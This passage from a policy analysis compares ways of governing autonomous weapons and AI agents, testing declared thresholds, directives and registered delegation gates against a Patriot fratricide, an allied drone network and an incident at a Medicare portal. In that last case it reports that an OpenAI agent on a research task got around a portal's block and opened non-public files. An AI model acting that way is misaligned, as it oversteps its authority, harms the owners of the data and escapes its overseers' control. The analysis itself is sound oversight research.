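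The allies could reduce this problem by applying a threshold only to shots that use the declaring state's weapons, data or airspace. D's declaration would then delay D's interceptors but not A's. Governments already have vetoes through national caveats and the red card, and a declared threshold would at least let the commander plan around them, for example by placing D's interceptors where drones take longer to arrive. This would help less if D's sensors contributed to the track, because D could then claim a say in the shot.

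Annett and Giordano argue that the delay can also be useful because it can give a person time to judge more accurately, particularly about proportionality and the risk to bystanders. The table counts only missed drones. If one of the ten were an allied reconnaissance drone with a broken transponder, B's rule would destroy it, while an operator might recognise it. But 20 seconds might not be enough, since the crew of the frigate Hessen had longer to check in 2024 and still fired at an American drone.

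Ally C might also object on legal grounds. It regards the shot as self-defence, which NATO's rules of engagement do not limit, but the strictest rule would make it wait for A's operator. C would probably keep some of its own weapons outside the shared system for that reason.

### A registered chain of delegation

Blycha and colleagues build on Australian defence policy, which requires each AI-enabled function to have an identifiable Accountable Officer. In their scheme, a registry links each machine to the defence organisation responsible for it and records the officer's name and the authority he has delegated. Anyone who delegates further issues a digital credential that can only narrow that authority, much as a NATO commander cannot delegate more than he received. A drone that directs a swarm would pass narrower credentials to the other drones. Investigators could then trace any drone's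 act back to the officer.

A planner writes the mission order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with fixed rules. Each rule states a condition, what the machine may or may not do, and whom it must notify. When an officer approves the plan, the register records the approval and his name. A software gate, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal interlock", checks every act before the machine performs it and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a named commander. For selected kinds of attack, the gates of several officers would all have to allow the act.

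In the fictional exercise Operation ACME VIGIL, a search-and-rescue drone flies in mountains where it will probably lose its link. Four of the rules are stored on a chip in the drone, which blocks any manoeuvre outside them whether or not the link works. The drone's authority ends at the limits set in the plan. When contact returns, the drone sends its records and stops if the officer withdrew its authority while the link was down.

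If Hepworth's casualty vehicle worked this way, it would not take the 7% detour unless the planners had written a rule for blocked tracks and failed messages. Without that rule, the wounded soldier might die. Fixed rules are safer than intent when the main danger is an unauthorised act, but more dangerous when the main danger is inaction. Blycha and colleagues leave the use of their scheme for lethal autonomous weapons, the machines that most worry governments, to a later paper.

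A record of who was responsible does not prevent harm. The gate partly answers this objection by checking an act beforehand, but it relies on what the machine reports about the world. A gate that allows fire at launchers will allow fire at a bus labelled as a launcher. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* adds that an agent's record can differ from its true state, so even a complete log may not explain why the software applied that label. A log can help prevent the next accident if somebody reads it soon enough and has the power to ground other machines of the same type.

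### The Tornado

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 understood their purpose and obeyed their rule, but they mistook the aircraft for an enemy missile. A statement of intent could not have corrected that mistake, though it might have changed the risk they took. Their commander could have told them that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, and that he would rather lose a radar than an aircrew. They might then have waited long enough for the software to reclassify the track, though he would have been asking them to risk their own lives on those odds.

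A directive had the best chance of preventing the accident. Its drafters could have watched a slowed-down simulation of a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder flying home past the battery, which would probably have shown that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They could also have allowed the battery to fire only with loaded Mode 1 codes and a working data link, and it had neither that night. But they would have had to choose the right scenario and take the result seriously. John Hawley's 1992 paper had not changed how the Army trained its crews.

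Declared thresholds would have changed little, because the weapon, the crew and the rule were all American. Britain could have affected the shot only if it had been allowed to set conditions for firing near its aircraft's return routes.

A registered gate would have allowed the launch, because the rule permitted fire at anti-radiation missiles and the track was labelled as one. Blycha and colleagues propose that the gate reject data whose source or integrity it cannot verify, but that check would not have stopped the launch, because the radar data was genuine and the software had misclassified it. The gate would mainly have helped the later inquiries, which could have looked up who had approved the rule.

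### The shared drone network

In the depot example, the allies agree that the purpose is to save the depot but disagree about who must approve the shot, so better statements of intent would not help them much. Intent could also become less clear as it moved through the network. Hepworth and colleagues expect a machine to split its task and delegate the parts to other machines. In a kill web, those machines may belong to other states, so a Spanish officer's intent might pass through Norwegian and then Estonian software, with a chance of error at each step.

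A directive could settle the rules before deployment. One common directive with national annexes would be more practical than a separate one for each of the 56 pairings of sensor and weapon. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work and later ones to draw on a growing library. In a shared network, however, a software update by any of the eight states could make the directive outdated.

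Declared thresholds fit this case best because they would make governments state rules that are now mostly secret. But the need for secrecy is also an obstacle, because if Russia learned that every shot required an operator's approval, it would know to send its drones all at once.

Blycha and colleagues propose that each state keep its own registry and that national systems be connected through contracts recording both states' caveats. Both gates would apply the same version of each caveat. Such a contract could include ally C's conditions on the use of its microphone data, which the published descriptions of NATO's data system do not cover. But if both gates must allow a shot, the strictest rule applies again, with the same delays and vetoes. The allies would also need a rule for the hours between one state changing a caveat and another loading the change.

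Registration would not save the allied reconnaissance drone in the example either. Other machines would recognise a friendly drone by its credential, but a drone whose radio had failed could not present one, just as it could not answer an IFF signal.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent was meant to find information about public spending on medicine, and it treated a refusal as an obstacle. An agent with the failsafe mode of Hepworth's vehicle might do the same, since it would relax a limit to serve its purpose. Only a firm limit would have helped, such as a ban on using anything closed to the public. OpenAI has not published the limits it set, so its agent may already have had a firm limit.

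A directive would have required somebody to sign for the agent, name the people responsible and decide which records they would review. The missing supervisor is the biggest gap in the public record, and a directive could have filled it and shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in. OpenAI runs its agents too often to write a directive for each run, so it would need one for each class of task. The people drafting it might not have foreseen that a question about medicine spending could end in a break-in.

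A declared threshold restrains an AI system only if the system is built to respect it. Services Australia in effect declared one when its portal blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent got around the block.

A gate outside the agent's control would have been more useful. OpenAI could have run one that refused requests for non-public files and alerted a named employee the same day. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that other parties be able to confirm automatically that an agent is acting on somebody's authority. With such a check, the portal could also have turned away agents without proof of that authority.

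However, OpenAI had given the agent a research task, so the agent could have presented valid proof that OpenAI sent it. That proof would not have given the agent permission to open the files. The check would also have failed if the agent had bypassed it.

### Trying the proposals out

Armed forces already have some of the tools for a trial. Devitt describes wargame software that can delay messages and corrupt sensor readings, and suggests that similar simulations could help commanders prepare directives. The software still needed development when she wrote. Blycha and colleagues mention simulation work that measures how far their scheme reduces harm, but it does not test the scheme with allied staff and their national rules.

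Oktenli's proposal would be the cheapest to try, because it needs no weapons. Teams from three allies could play the ten-drone raid in one room under each threshold in turn, using recorded radar tracks and a clock. If the organisers included an allied aircraft among the tracks, they could count friendly losses as well as missed drones. Governments might not reveal their actual rules even to allies, in which case the exercise would test only the rules they were willing to share.
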